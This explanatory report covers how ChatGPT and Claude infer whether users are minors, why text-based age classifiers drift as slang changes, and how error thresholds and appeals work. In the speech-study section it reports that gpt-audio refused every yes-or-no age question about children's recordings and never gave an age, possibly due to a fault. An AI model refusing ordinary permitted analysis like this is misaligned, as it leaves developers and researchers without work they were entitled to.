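# Inferring users' ages from text for AI safeguards as each generation's language changes

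## Why chatbots guess users' ages, and why the guess can go out of date

Some companies that run AI chatbots estimate whether each user is under 18. Users they take for minors may get a version of the chatbot with stricter rules, or may lose access to their accounts until they prove their age. The estimate can draw on several kinds of evidence, including how people write. Writing goes out of date as evidence because teenagers keep some of their vocabulary as they grow up, and the next group of teenagers brings in new words.

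The slang word "rizz", meaning romantic charm, entered the language in 2021, according to Merriam-Webster's *Skibidi, Mog & More*. Suppose a company had collected chat messages that year, along with the writers' ages, and one writer was a 15-year-old who used the word every day. In that collection, "rizz" would be fair evidence of a teenager. The same person turns 20 in 2026. If they still use the word, a program built on the 2021 messages would still count it as a sign of youth, even though the writer is now an adult. Both minors and adults may well be using the word, though, since Merriam-Webster lists it with the slang of Generation Alpha, the children born from about 2010 onwards.

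Sali Tagliamonte and Derek Denis examined instant messages between teenagers in Toronto in a 2008 paper described in the Dictionary.com article *Is Text Messaging Ruining English?* The older teenagers were already giving up "lol" for "haha", and Tagliamonte's 16-year-old daughter remembered "lol" as something she wrote as a kid, so within that group it suggested a younger writer. Adamic, Develin and Weinsberg (2015), in *The Not-So-Universal Language of Laughter*, searched a week of Facebook posts and comments for written laughter. Only 1.9% of the people who laughed in writing chose "lol", and they were the oldest group, with a median age of about 28, as The Christian Science Monitor's *'Haha' vs. 'LOL'* reported. A program that had learned from the Toronto teenagers to treat "lol" as a sign of a younger writer would have wrongly taken these Facebook users to be younger than the rest.

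The comparison is rough because one study used instant messages from a single city and the other used Facebook posts. Neither followed the same people over time, so the 28-year-olds may have kept "lol" from their teens or picked it up later, though sociolinguists have ways to distinguish the two. The Toronto study also found that abbreviations and other stereotypical features of teenage writing made up only about 3% of the material, so a program that depends on them has little evidence to use in any one conversation.

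### From a message to a set of rules

The program in these examples is a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories. An age classifier uses text or other signals to estimate a user's age or the probability that the user is under 18. Its makers start with training data, which are examples with known answers, such as messages from people whose ages they know. They adjust the model until its answers fit those examples, then run it on people whose ages they don't know. The model returns a score for each person, often the probability, from 0 to 1, that the person is a minor.

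Suppose, as a made-up example, that a service has 1,000 users, 200 of them minors, and that 10% of the minors and 1% of the adults write "rizz" in the year the training data comes from. That makes 20 minors and 8 adults, so someone who writes the word has a 20/28, or about 71%, chance of being a minor. Five years later, the service has the same mix of ages, but 4% of minors and 4% of adults write the word, which makes 8 minors and 32 adults. The chance is now 8/40, or 20%, the same as the share of minors among all users, but the old classifier still returns 71%.

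A frozen classifier is one that stays in use after its training date without retraining. The one in the example fails because of concept drift, a change over time in how the inputs relate to the true answer. It would still score as well as ever on the old messages. Actual classifiers combine many cues, so one outdated word does limited damage, though words that came into fashion together may also go out of date together. Much of this happens because each age group is continually refilled by a new cohort, meaning the people born in the same year or span of years. Every year, for example, a new cohort turns 15.

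A service can use the score for policy routing, which means using an estimate about the user to choose which set of rules, or which version of the service, applies. Somebody has to decide how high a score triggers the stricter rules, and any threshold will lead to some errors. The classifier will treat some people under 18 as adults (missed minors) and some adults as minors (misrouted adults). Recall is the share of actual minors whom the classifier flags as minors. If it flags 88 out of 100, recall is 88%, roughly the level implied by a press report on OpenAI's system that The Decoder relayed in March 2026. Recall is calculated only from minors, so a classifier that flagged every user would score 100%.

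Language change can contribute to both errors at once. A 20-year-old who still writes "rizz" may be misclassified as a minor, while a 15-year-old whose slang is newer than the training data may be classified as an adult because the classifier recognises less of it.

A company could avoid guessing by requiring every user to verify their age with an identity document, a face scan or a similar check. OpenAI and Anthropic instead infer age first and keep verification mainly for users who dispute the result. The industry still hasn't settled on terms for these methods. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* distinguishes verification from age estimation, which uses biometrics or an email address, and from age inference, which uses behaviour and patterns of use. An international standard, ISO/IEC 27566-1, is meant partly to define these terms.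 In these terms, what OpenAI calls "age prediction" is inference.

### OpenAI's age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

In September 2025, OpenAI said it wanted ChatGPT to give adults more latitude than teenagers. For example, it wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the model should not give instructions for suicide by default, but should help an adult write a story in which a suicide occurs. To decide which rules to apply, OpenAI said it would estimate age "based on how people use ChatGPT". In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company conceded that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to do this. When it was unsure, it said, it would default to the under-18 experience and let adults prove their age, accepting that more adults would be misclassified so that fewer minors would be missed.

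On 20 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it was rolling out an age-prediction model on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The signals it named were the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. For accounts that the model places under 18, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. Adults misclassified as under 18 can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside identity-verification company. OpenAI also said that it learns from deployment which signals improve accuracy and keeps refining the model, but the announcement doesn't include a retraining schedule or explain how the company learns users' true ages.

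By autumn 2026, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* listed "general topics you talk about" among its examples of signals, along with how and when the account is used (including the times of day) and how long it has existed. The January list did not include topics. The system can move an account into the teen experience even if the user gave a date of birth at sign-up.

OpenAI also warns on that page that predictions can change over time. An updated prediction may move an account from the adult rules to the teen rules. The account stays active, and the owner receives an email and a prompt to verify. OpenAI doesn't explain there what triggers an update. The user's habits may have changed, OpenAI may have more data about them, or it may have changed the model, and an outsider can't tell which. Once a user has verified, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so a verified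 adult is also protected from any later drift in the classifier.

The age estimate became much more consequential on 18 August 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI automatically places users in it if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that teenagers don't need to open a new account or change anything (quoted in Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The launch covered free and paid personal plans worldwide, with full availability in Australia due on 8 September, MacRumors reported in *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

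ChatGPT for Teens is a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for an account, rather than a separate underlying model, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Some of these extend the January restrictions. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, and it reminds the user to take breaks. For schoolwork, Study Mode answers with guiding questions and steps, and users who seem to be trying to shortcut an assignment get a reminder to use it. Parents with linked accounts can set hours when Study Mode is on by default.

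This change affects misclassified adults more than the one in January did. A 20-year-old university student whom the classifier mistakes for a 16-year-old now gets homework reminders as well as content limits. Even before the launch, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* had reported that adults were stuck with the teen restrictions. A minor whom the classifier misses gets none of the teen settings. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that its adult-registered test accounts never switched to those settings, even after testers said they were 13.

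### Anthropic's adults-only rule

Anthropic has no teen version of its chatbot, Claude, and requires users to confirm that they are 18 or over when they set up an account. In December 2025 it said that classifiers flag a conversation for review if the user gives an age under 18, and that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. It was also developing a new classifier to detect "more subtle conversational signs" that a user might be underage.

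A stated age would stay reliable longer than some subtler signs. "I'm 14" will mean the same thing in ten years. The subtler signs could include life-stage cues, found in what people say about their circumstances, or style cues, found in how they say it. A mention of a maths teacher is a life-stage cue and should also remain fairly reliable, while a turn of phrase that is current for two years is a style cue and would go out of date sooner. Anthropic has not published which kind of subtler sign it has in mind.

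Anthropic says in its current help page, *Age assurance on Claude*, dated 18 May 2026, that it has systems to detect possible minors and disables accounts based on "indicators of minor activity". It does not name the indicators, so it remains unclear whether those systems now include the subtler classifier. To get a disabled account reinstated, the owner can go to Yoti, an outside age-verification company, and pass a facial age estimate, show an identity document or share proof of age from Yoti's own app. An adult who writes like a teenager therefore risks losing some features on ChatGPT, and all access to Claude until they complete the check.

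Anthropic also gets evidence of users' ages from app stores. According to its *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, new laws in certain US states require app stores to verify users' ages and pass the information to developers, and Claude's mobile app blocks anyone the store reports as under 18. The requirement is taking effect state by state. Where it applies, this check doesn't depend on users' slang, but it can be wrong if a family's app-store account lists the wrong age.

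### What the companies do not disclose

Neither company has disclosed whether its system uses writing style, or how much weight it gives it. OpenAI's lists of signals do not mention slang or spelling, but OpenAI introduces them with "including" and "for example", so the model may still use them. "General topics" refers to what people discuss, which a system could track even if it does not use style. "Usage patterns" could cover almost anything. Anthropic's phrase about conversational signs comes closer to describing text, but it referred to a classifier that was still in development.

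Research on text-only classifiers therefore covers only one component of these products' age estimates. A finding that such classifiers lose accuracy within a few years would apply directly to ChatGPT if its estimate depends heavily on writing style, but would matter much less if the estimate depends mostly on the hours of use and the age of the account. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot tell which is the case.

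The other components can also drift. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and OpenAI intends it for people aged 13 and up. When age prediction arrived in January 2026, the oldest accounts were about three years old, so a 16-year-old could own one without having broken the age rule. From late 2027, some accounts will be more than five years old, and any of their owners who respected the minimum age will be adults. Account age will then be much better evidence than it was at the start. OpenAI can work out this change in advance. Slang changes on no fixed schedule, and adults can borrow it or keep using it for as long as they like, so it is harder to predict when an age estimate from text will stop being valid.

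## What a person's writing reveals about age

The amount of text available to age classifiers varies widely. In *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues used an average of 7,250 words from each of 19,320 bloggers, who had reported their own ages. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a name, a short biography and at most three tweets per person. A new chatbot user may have written even less.

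### From messages to a score

The older method turns the text into features, which are numbers that describe it. The simplest are word counts, such as how often a person writes "homework" per thousand words. Developers can also measure topics by grouping words that tend to occur together. Or they can use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A training program then finds a weight for each feature.

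Suppose a classifier looks for just two words. It starts from −1.4, adds 1.5 if the person has mentioned homework and subtracts 2 if the person has mentioned rent. It then converts the total, z, into a probability that the person is a minor, using the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Someone who has mentioned neither word gets 20%. Mentioning only homework raises the probability to 52%, while mentioning both words lowers it to 13%. This method is called logistic regression, and a real classifier does the same sum with thousands of features. To predict an age in years, developers can fit the sum directly to people's ages, as Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues did with counts of single words in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (2014). To sort people into several age groups, developers can give each group its own weights and pick the group with the highest total.

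Instead of extracting features, a developer can give the messages to a large language model with written instructions. Yang and colleagues told GPT-5 to go through the clues step by step, then return an age group and a confidence between 0 and 1. That confidence may be much less informative than a trained classifier's probability, although it looks similar. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) had six language models match short texts to their writers. For five of them, stated confidence either had no detectable relation to whether the model was right or was higher when it was wrong.

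### Why style and circumstances track age

Argamon and colleagues sorted bloggers into three groups, aged 13–17, 23–27 and 33–47. Always guessing the largest group would have been right 42.7% of the time. A classifier using function words (such as "the" and "of") and parts of speech, which they treated as style, was right 66.9% of the time, compared with 75.5% for one using 1,000 content words and 77.7% for one using both. The content words that best identified teenagers included "school" and "bored", but also "haha", "lol" and "wanna". Bloggers in their twenties wrote "apartment", "office" and "job", and the oldest group wrote "husband", "wife" and "children". The content list mixes life-stage cues with style cues, so its higher score can't be credited to life stage alone.

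Life-stage cues track age because laws and institutions treat people differently by age. Children have to attend school, and few landlords will sign a lease with a 14-year-old. These links don't depend on fashion, but they are less reliable around the 18th birthday. A pupil in the last year of school may be 17 or 18, and may have the same teachers, homework and parental rules before and after the birthday.

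Style is less directly connected to age. People use language partly to show who they are and which group they belong to, so Nguyen and colleagues argue that language reflects social age, meaning a person's position in life, more closely than chronological age. They ran an online game in which thousands of players guessed the age and sex of 200 Dutch Twitter users from 20 to 40 tweets each. Players often underestimated older users' ages. They also misjudged sex, and 77% took one 16-year-old boy for a girl. He mostly talked with female friends on Twitter, and the researchers suggest that he had adapted his style to theirs. An adult with much younger friends could mislead an age classifier in the same way.

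Rosenthal and McKeown (2011), in *Age Prediction in Blogs*, found that younger bloggers used more emoticons, acronyms, slang and capital letters, and wrote shorter sentences. They compared people born in different years, so their results don't show whether the bloggers would drop these habits as they aged.

How well style reveals age also depends on which model is reading. In Lee's study, three students had answered the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand in a community-college biology exam. The 17-year-old's answer was abstract and cautious, while the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. Lee gave the models all three answers and asked them to match each one to a label with the writer's age and sex. Claude Fable 5 labelled the teenager's answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials, but DeepSeek V4 did so in only 4 of 42 and usually assigned it to the 28-year-old woman. When Lee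 removed the labels and asked for an age, even the best model's estimate fitted a 17-year-old only a third of the time.

Telling the models in one extra sentence that writers may adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's overall accuracy from 63% to 84%, but made no detectable difference to the three weakest models. Lee chose only three answers, and chose them because they defied expectations, so the error rates are weak evidence about teenagers in general. But they do show how a classifier could miss a minor who writes to a chatbot as they would to a teacher, even if no slang has gone out of date.

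Some researchers looking for teenage writers now tell language models which cues to trust. The prompt in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) told GPT-4o mini to ignore slang and informal language when looking for posts by people aged 13 to 17. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), the prompt treated slang as a weak clue, never enough by itself. School and parental control were strong clues, and the model could also identify a writer as a teenager if at least three moderate clues, such as homework or prom, clearly fitted teenage life. The labels were used only for screening and weren't checked against verified ages, so they can't show whether this ranking of clues works. Yang and colleagues give slang a bigger role, listing it with abbreviations, memes and emojis among the signs of a younger user.

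### What feature-based systems achieved

Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017), in *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?*, found 44 studies that predicted age, overwhelmingly from text. Many reported an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of people placed in a group who belong there) and recall (the share of people who belong in a group who are placed there). F1 is high only when both are high. The average F1 was 0.91 for studies with two age groups, 0.73 for three and 0.71 for four. Reported accuracy ranged from 43% to 95%, but the reviewers warned that accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger than the others. For example, if 20% of a service's users are minors, a classifier that labels everyone an adult is 80% accurate.

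An average of 0.91 may not carry over to telling minors from adults, even though that is also a choice between two groups, because accuracy depends heavily on where the boundary falls. Rosenthal and McKeown describe a 2006 attempt by Burger and Henderson to sort bloggers into over and under 18, which did no better than always guessing the larger group. They also report that Tam and Martell, in 2009, could tell teenagers from people in their thirties or older with more than 90% accuracy in chat messages, but the best result for telling teenagers from people in their twenties was 76%.

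Argamon and colleagues had avoided this difficulty by leaving out everyone aged 18 to 22. Many of the blogs ran for several years, so a writer could have moved from one age group to another. The researchers acknowledged that the gap might make their task slightly easier than the real one. A service that has to separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds can't leave those users out.

Young people's writing may contain usable clues to their age. In *How Old Do You Think I Am?*, a 2013 conference paper on Twitter users, Nguyen, Gravel and colleagues found that most differences in language between ages occur at young ages, and that an automatic system guessed age better than people did. Distinguishing 15-year-olds from 25-year-olds is still much easier than distinguishing 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

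*Aged to Perfection* (Tang, 2025), a more recent study, used transcripts of everyday conversations from the British National Corpus 2014, a large collection of contemporary British English. Tang sorted the speakers into five age groups: 0–12, 13–19, 20–35, 36–55 and 56 or over. The best classifier, a linear support vector machine, placed about 73% of speakers in the right group. Putting everyone in the largest group would apparently have scored about 40%.

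Most of that gain came from the words used. Tang's best model reached 50% with only sentence structure, and 62% with hesitations, discourse markers (such as "well") and a measure of formality. Adding all of these to the word features lowered the linear classifier's score slightly, to 71%. The distinctive words were often about people's circumstances: "mummy" and "chocolate" for children, "email" and "business" for adults, and "church" and "hospital" for the oldest group. Teenagers and young adults stood out for swearing.

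Tang's result doesn't show how well the classifier would find minors, because the group from 13 to 19 contains both minors and adults. Labelling a 17-year-old or a 19-year-old a teenager counts as correct in both cases. The errors also clustered between neighbouring groups, where a service with an age limit needs the most precision.

Language models have made the method more convenient because they need no task-specific training, but inferring age is still difficult. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 263 adult American users of X, using six age groups. From names alone, it chose the right group 35% of the time. Adding a biography raised this to 44%, adding one tweet raised it to 51%, and adding two more tweets raised it to only 52%. Even with all this information, the average error was almost seven years. Because the sample included only adults, the study can't show how often the model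 would mistake a minor for an adult, but an error of that size would be serious for a 16-year-old user.

### Inferring age from a whole conversation

People often tell a chatbot what they need help with and why, so their circumstances may emerge over several messages. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, built a system to detect minors who never state their age. They tested it on 8,328 synthetic dialogues in Chinese, generating 4,338 from anonymised requests for psychological support and 3,990 from the topics of 24 school textbooks and 15 adult courses or examinations.

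The 6,663 dialogues for training and tuning contained explicit anchors, which are direct statements about the speaker's age or stage of life. The 1,665 test dialogues contained none, and their scenarios came from different families, so a system could not succeed by recognising a familiar situation. The adults were also deliberately hard to identify as adults. Some were young adults with worries much like a teenager's. Others were at university or preparing for a professional examination, so they used many of the same words as schoolchildren.

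Much of the system's job is to work out whom each clue describes. A mother may write that her son has a maths test tomorrow, and a man of 50 may remember a strict teacher. Neither clue shows that the current speaker is at school. The system must also ignore quoted material and any guess the chatbot made earlier in the conversation. It must support each piece of direct evidence with a short exact or near-exact quotation from the dialogue.

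The system relies mainly on life-stage cues, such as a school assignment or a lasting adult responsibility. It counts emotion, family conflict and communication style only when several of them fit together and no stronger clue contradicts them. When it finds too little evidence either way, it labels the speaker an adult. Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't verify adulthood, and that a real service could ask the user a question or apply cautious rules instead.

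The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, stayed fixed. The researchers built a "harness" around it, made up of instructions, checks and up to three similar training examples per case. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, received the system's mistakes on the tuning dialogues and proposed changes to the harness. An automatic test accepted 11 of the 25 proposals. To be accepted, a change had to improve at least one measure without lowering F1 or breaking other requirements.

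Zhang and colleagues treated the decision to estimate a user's age separately from the estimate itself. They didn't want the system to profile everyone who mentioned school, so they wrote a description of when it should step in and refined it on a separate set of requests. On 192 new requests, the system with the refined description caught 86% of those that called for an age estimate, up from 71.5%, with slightly more false alarms. It still missed about one in seven, and the classifier's accuracy doesn't matter in those cases because it never runs.

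The researchers compared the full system with the same Gemini model given a direct prompt, which also explained how to tell the speaker from other people. They also fine-tuned a smaller language model, a Chinese RoBERTa encoder, on the labelled dialogues.

| Method | Precision for minors | Recall for minors | F1 for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder | 0.674 | 0.636 | 0.654 |
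| Gemini with a direct prompt | 0.832 | 0.882 | 0.856 |
| Gemini with the full system | 0.936 | 0.904 | 0.920 |

The full system helped adults more than minors. The test included 833 minors and 832 adults. The scores imply that the full system missed about 80 minors, compared with 98 for the direct prompt, and mistook about 51 adults for minors, compared with about 149. Much of the improvement for adults came from context. Without the retrieved examples and the information about timing and scenario, precision dropped to 0.867, although recall rose slightly.

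Half the speakers in the test that produced these scores were minors, and about one in sixteen of the speakers it flagged was an adult. With the same error rates, about one in five flagged users would be an adult on the imaginary service from the first section, which has 200 minors among 1,000 users.

The system did much worse on harder dialogues. The researchers picked 40 test dialogues, most of them difficult, and gave them to 50 non-expert adults aged 20 to 30. The average reader got 72.6% right, but only 54.8% on the dialogues the researchers had classed as borderline. The readers' majority vote was right on 86.8% of the 38 dialogues that didn't end in a tie. The system's three runs scored 60%, 77.5% and 65% on the same 40 dialogues, so two of the three did worse than the average reader. Forty dialogues are too few for a precise comparison, but these scores suggest that the system's F1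 of 0.920 overstates how well it handles difficult cases.

Synthetic data cannot show how often real teenagers reveal their circumstances to a chatbot, or how they write when they do. The generator wrote the dialogues to match existing labels, so any teenage style in them is the generator's version, which may be a stereotype or a few years old. Real minors may also hide their age on purpose. Moving from explicit to implicit clues makes inference harder, but the collection cannot test the effect of change over time because it doesn't follow real writers from one year to the next. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't directly establish performance on real platforms.

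### Children's speech, with and without the sound

Young children tend to talk to AI systems rather than type. Many voice products still convert speech to text before passing it to a language model, so the model has the same kind of evidence as a text classifier. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence of age this conversion removes. They used recordings of American children under 13 and asked each model whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was.

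One study compared recordings of about 30 seconds from 250 children aged about 8 to 11 with exact transcripts of the same speech. From the transcripts alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o each judged the child to be over 13 in 51.7% of cases, and Gemini judged the speaker to be over 18 in 29.7%. With the recordings, the error rates fell to 11.6% for Gemini and 2.5% for the audio version of GPT-4o. The children's words alone often weren't childish enough for the models to recognise them as children.

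Less text made the estimates worse. When the researchers cut the clips to about six seconds, Gemini's average estimate from transcripts rose from 11.3 to 16.2 years, and that of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni rose from 14.9 to 22.4. This may be because a few ordinary words contain no sign of childhood, so the models default to an adult age. If so, safeguards would be most likely to miss a child at the start of a conversation, when there is little text to judge from.

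The results also depended on whether the question called for a yes-or-no answer or a numerical age. On the six-second transcripts, Nemotron classified the speaker as over 13 only 1.2% of the time, even though its average age estimate for the same children was 22.4 years. GPT-4o's yes-or-no errors fell to 12.0% on the shorter transcripts, but the share of its numerical estimates at 13 or above rose from 9.5% to 28.2%. A company that tested only one form of the question could badly misjudge its classifier.

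Because every speaker was under 13, a model that always answered "no" to the yes-or-no questions would have scored perfectly on them. The study therefore did not measure how many adults these models would misroute, or how they would treat a 16-year-old. The models are also much less capable than the strongest ones of late 2026. The comparison between sound and transcript is more informative than the exact error rates because it used the same children and the same words.

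The researchers also ran into two failures unrelated to the children. A faulty software library garbled the recordings on their way to Gemini, which still returned confident estimates averaging 36.8 years for children whose average age was 7.4. Then, in May 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview and replaced it with gpt-audio. On recordings from 28 children, gpt-audio refused to answer both yes-or-no questions all 924 times each was asked. When asked for an age, it never gave one, and sometimes asked for the clip it had already received.

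The earlier model had also refused most questions about the scripted recordings in this set, though it had refused almost none about the 30-second classroom recordings. Stewart and colleagues couldn't rule out that a technical fault had kept the audio from reaching gpt-audio. Either way, developers who had tested their product's age check on the old model could not have relied on the result. The check would have missed none of these children or all of them, depending on whether it treated a refusal as a sign of a child or of an adult. An age check can therefore go out of date even when children's language stays the same, because the supplier can replace the model.

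### Schoolwork, second languages and dialects

Parents, teachers and tutors bring school assignments to chatbots, and so do adults who are finishing school late. A classifier that treats homework as a sign of youth may misclassify them as minors. Zhang and colleagues included university students and people preparing for professional examinations for this reason, but the half of their data built from textbooks and courses is labelled by curriculum level. All school-level work in that half is therefore labelled as a minor's, even though a 35-year-old might be retaking a school mathematics exam. The system also counts a school assignment as strong evidence that the user is a minor, so it would probably flag such a person unless they mentioned a job or a child.

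Information about an institution can mislead in a similar way. When Lee told the models that the three answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Saying they came from a written survey caused no such drop. Lee suggests the model may have treated a fact about the setting as a fact about the people in it, but did not test this.

Adults writing in a second language may be mistaken for younger people, but the evidence is indirect. Argamon and colleagues found that older bloggers used determiners such as "the" more often, and that Russian, Czech and Bulgarian speakers tend to leave out "the" when writing in English. Russian and Czech have no definite article, and Bulgarian attaches its own to the end of a word. An adult who leaves out "the" for this reason would lack one sign of an older writer. Grammatical mistakes may have a similar effect.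 After Lee revealed the right answers, DeepSeek V4's explanation was that it had taken a grammatical slip by the 45-year-old as adolescent, although Lee cautions that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Second-language writing affects some related tools. *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (2018) used software that estimated writers' education from their text, and suggests that spelling errors by non-native speakers may have made some people appear less educated. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (Wyss and Overdorf, 2025) studied a program that matches anonymous texts to their authors. The program was more likely to confuse non-native writers who shared a first language with one another than to confuse native speakers with one another. Neither result concerns age, and there appears to be no published test of whether age classifiers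 make more errors with second-language writers.

Dialect can also mislead a classifier about age. Young Americans of all backgrounds have taken up many African American English words that adults in Black communities may have used all their lives. Yang and colleagues list "finna" (about to) as a sign of African American English and treat internet slang as a sign of youth, but one word can be both. If a classifier learns such a word mainly from teenagers who borrowed it, the classifier will treat the ordinary vocabulary of some Black adults as evidence that they are minors. Retraining on newer messages might not help, because those messages could contain the same pattern.

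As with second-language writers, there seems to be no published test of an age classifier by dialect. Such a test would compare how often the classifier flags adults who speak African American English and other adults of the same known ages. The nearest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), which compared ratings of texts in African American English and in standard American English. All 19 models rated the speakers of African American English as less educated and their tone as less professional. These ratings show that the models respond to dialect when they judge a writer, but not whether dialect affects their estimates of age.

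## How an age estimate decides which rules apply

A classifier score of 0.3 means an estimated 30% chance that the user is a minor. The service still has to choose a set of rules for that user, and the rules for the more likely age group aren't always the best choice. If the scores are accurate, a service that applied its teen rules to everyone with a score of 0.3 would be treating about seven in ten of them as teens when they were adults, but that might be worth it to protect the other three.

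### Setting the threshold

A service can work out its threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, C_adult the cost of misrouting an adult and C_minor the cost of missing a minor. Treating the user as a minor is a mistake only if they are an adult, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_adult. Treating them as an adult is a mistake only if they are a minor, so the expected cost is p × C_minor. Flagging the user is the cheaper choice when

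(1 − p) × C_adult < p × C_minor,

which rearranges to

p > C_adult / (C_adult + C_minor).

If treating a minor as an adult is nine times worse than treating an adult as a minor, the service should flag anyone whose probability of being a minor is above 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. That includes a user who is 85% likely to be an adult. Most users just above the threshold will be adults, even if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

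Nobody can measure the harm from each error exactly, but the formula uses only the ratio between the two harms. A company's threshold also implies a ratio, so one that flags users only above 0.5 is treating the two errors as equally bad, even if it didn't intend to.

How much worse it is to miss a minor than to misroute an adult depends partly on what the adult version contains. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested letting adults use ChatGPT for erotica, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Missing a minor would be a more serious error if the adult version allowed erotic chats. If it became 19 times worse than misrouting an adult, the threshold for treating a user as a minor would fall to a probability of 0.05, and the same classifier would misroute more adults. OpenAI postponed this "adult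 mode" indefinitely in early March 2026, partly because of technical challenges, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

The formula also applies to new users, for whom the classifier has almost no evidence. The best estimate of a new user's chance of being a minor is the share of minors among all new users. If that share is 20% and the threshold is 0.1, everyone should start under the teen rules and stay there until evidence of adulthood brings their estimate below the threshold. OpenAI's default to the teen experience when it is unsure fits this approach. But OpenAI also uses stated age as a signal, so an adult date of birth at sign-up may be enough to avoid the default.

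### Teen rules or a closed account

If a classifier wrongly flags a 20-year-old ChatGPT user as a minor, the user can stay on the teen rules without verifying their age, and the account's settings show which age category applies. OpenAI also shows no ads in accounts it predicts belong to minors, so the mistake may cost the company some revenue. On Claude, the same user would lose all access until they passed Anthropic's age check.

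C_adult, the harm from misrouting an adult, is therefore higher for a service that closes accounts than for one with a teen version. Suppose misrouting an adult does 6 units of harm on the service that closes accounts and 1 unit on the one with a teen version, while missing a minor does 9 units on both. The threshold for the service that closes accounts is then 6/(6 + 9), or 0.4.

Suppose 100 users have a score of 0.2, and 80 of them are adults and 20 are minors. Flagging none of them does 180 units of harm on either service. Flagging them all does 80 units on the first service and 480 on the second. The first service should therefore flag them all, and the second should flag none, even though it will miss all 20 minors. A company that closes accounts must either require stronger evidence and miss more minors, or shut out many adults.

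A higher threshold can also make an outdated classifier more harmful to adults. In the "rizz" example, the old classifier assigned a 71% chance of being a minor to users whose real chance had dropped to 20%. With a threshold of 0.1, the service would flag these users even with an accurate score. With a threshold of 0.4, the outdated score would cause the service to close accounts it should have left open.

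A 15-year-old flagged by ChatGPT can still use it for schoolwork, but one flagged by Anthropic loses their Claude account and may move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. C_minor should therefore include only the harm that flagging would prevent, which is smaller if many of the flagged minors would meet the same harm elsewhere.

The burden on adults depends heavily on how easily they can appeal. OpenAI's verification company, Persona, may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or, in some countries, both. The option isn't available on every account. OpenAI may also restrict an account that reaches the limit on unsuccessful attempts, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*. Yoti, which does the checks for Anthropic, offers a face scan, but the scan only estimates age, so an 18-year-old who looks no older than 17 may need a document.

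Even a successful appeal can take effort. In *Help with age verification*, a thread on AppleVis, a site for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, one Claude user described trying to use Yoti's app. The user had to scan a code shown on another device, and the only one available was a school laptop, where they expected Claude to be blocked. It wasn't, and they could see well enough to line up the phone's camera. One post can't show how often this happens, but a user with no second device or less sight might not have been able to scan the code.

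Anthropic cannot correct a wrong age that comes from an app store. The user has to contact Apple or Google, and may need help from the parent or guardian who entered the age when setting up the account.

### When the service estimates again

An updated prediction can move a ChatGPT account into or out of the teen version. If the threshold is 0.1, a user whose score rises from 0.09 to 0.11 gets different rules after a very small change in the evidence. A service could reduce this switching by using two thresholds, for instance moving accounts into the teen version above 0.1 and out of it only below 0.05. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it does this.

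Repeating the estimate also makes it more likely that an adult will at some point be wrongly treated as a minor. If an adult had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged each month, the chance of it happening at least once in a year would be about 11%. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because the same habits would affect every estimate, so the estimates wouldn't be independent. Repeating the estimate is still useful because it gives the service more chances to catch a minor it missed.

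When a user is correctly flagged as a minor, the flag becomes outdated once they turn 18. If OpenAI has a verified date of birth, it then moves the account out of ChatGPT for Teens. Otherwise, the user may have to verify their age or wait for the prediction to change.

### The errors in a service with 1,000 users

Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 users are minors. Its classifier has a recall of 88% and also flags 5% of adults.

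| | Treated as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minors | 88 | 12 |
| 900 adults | 45 | 855 |

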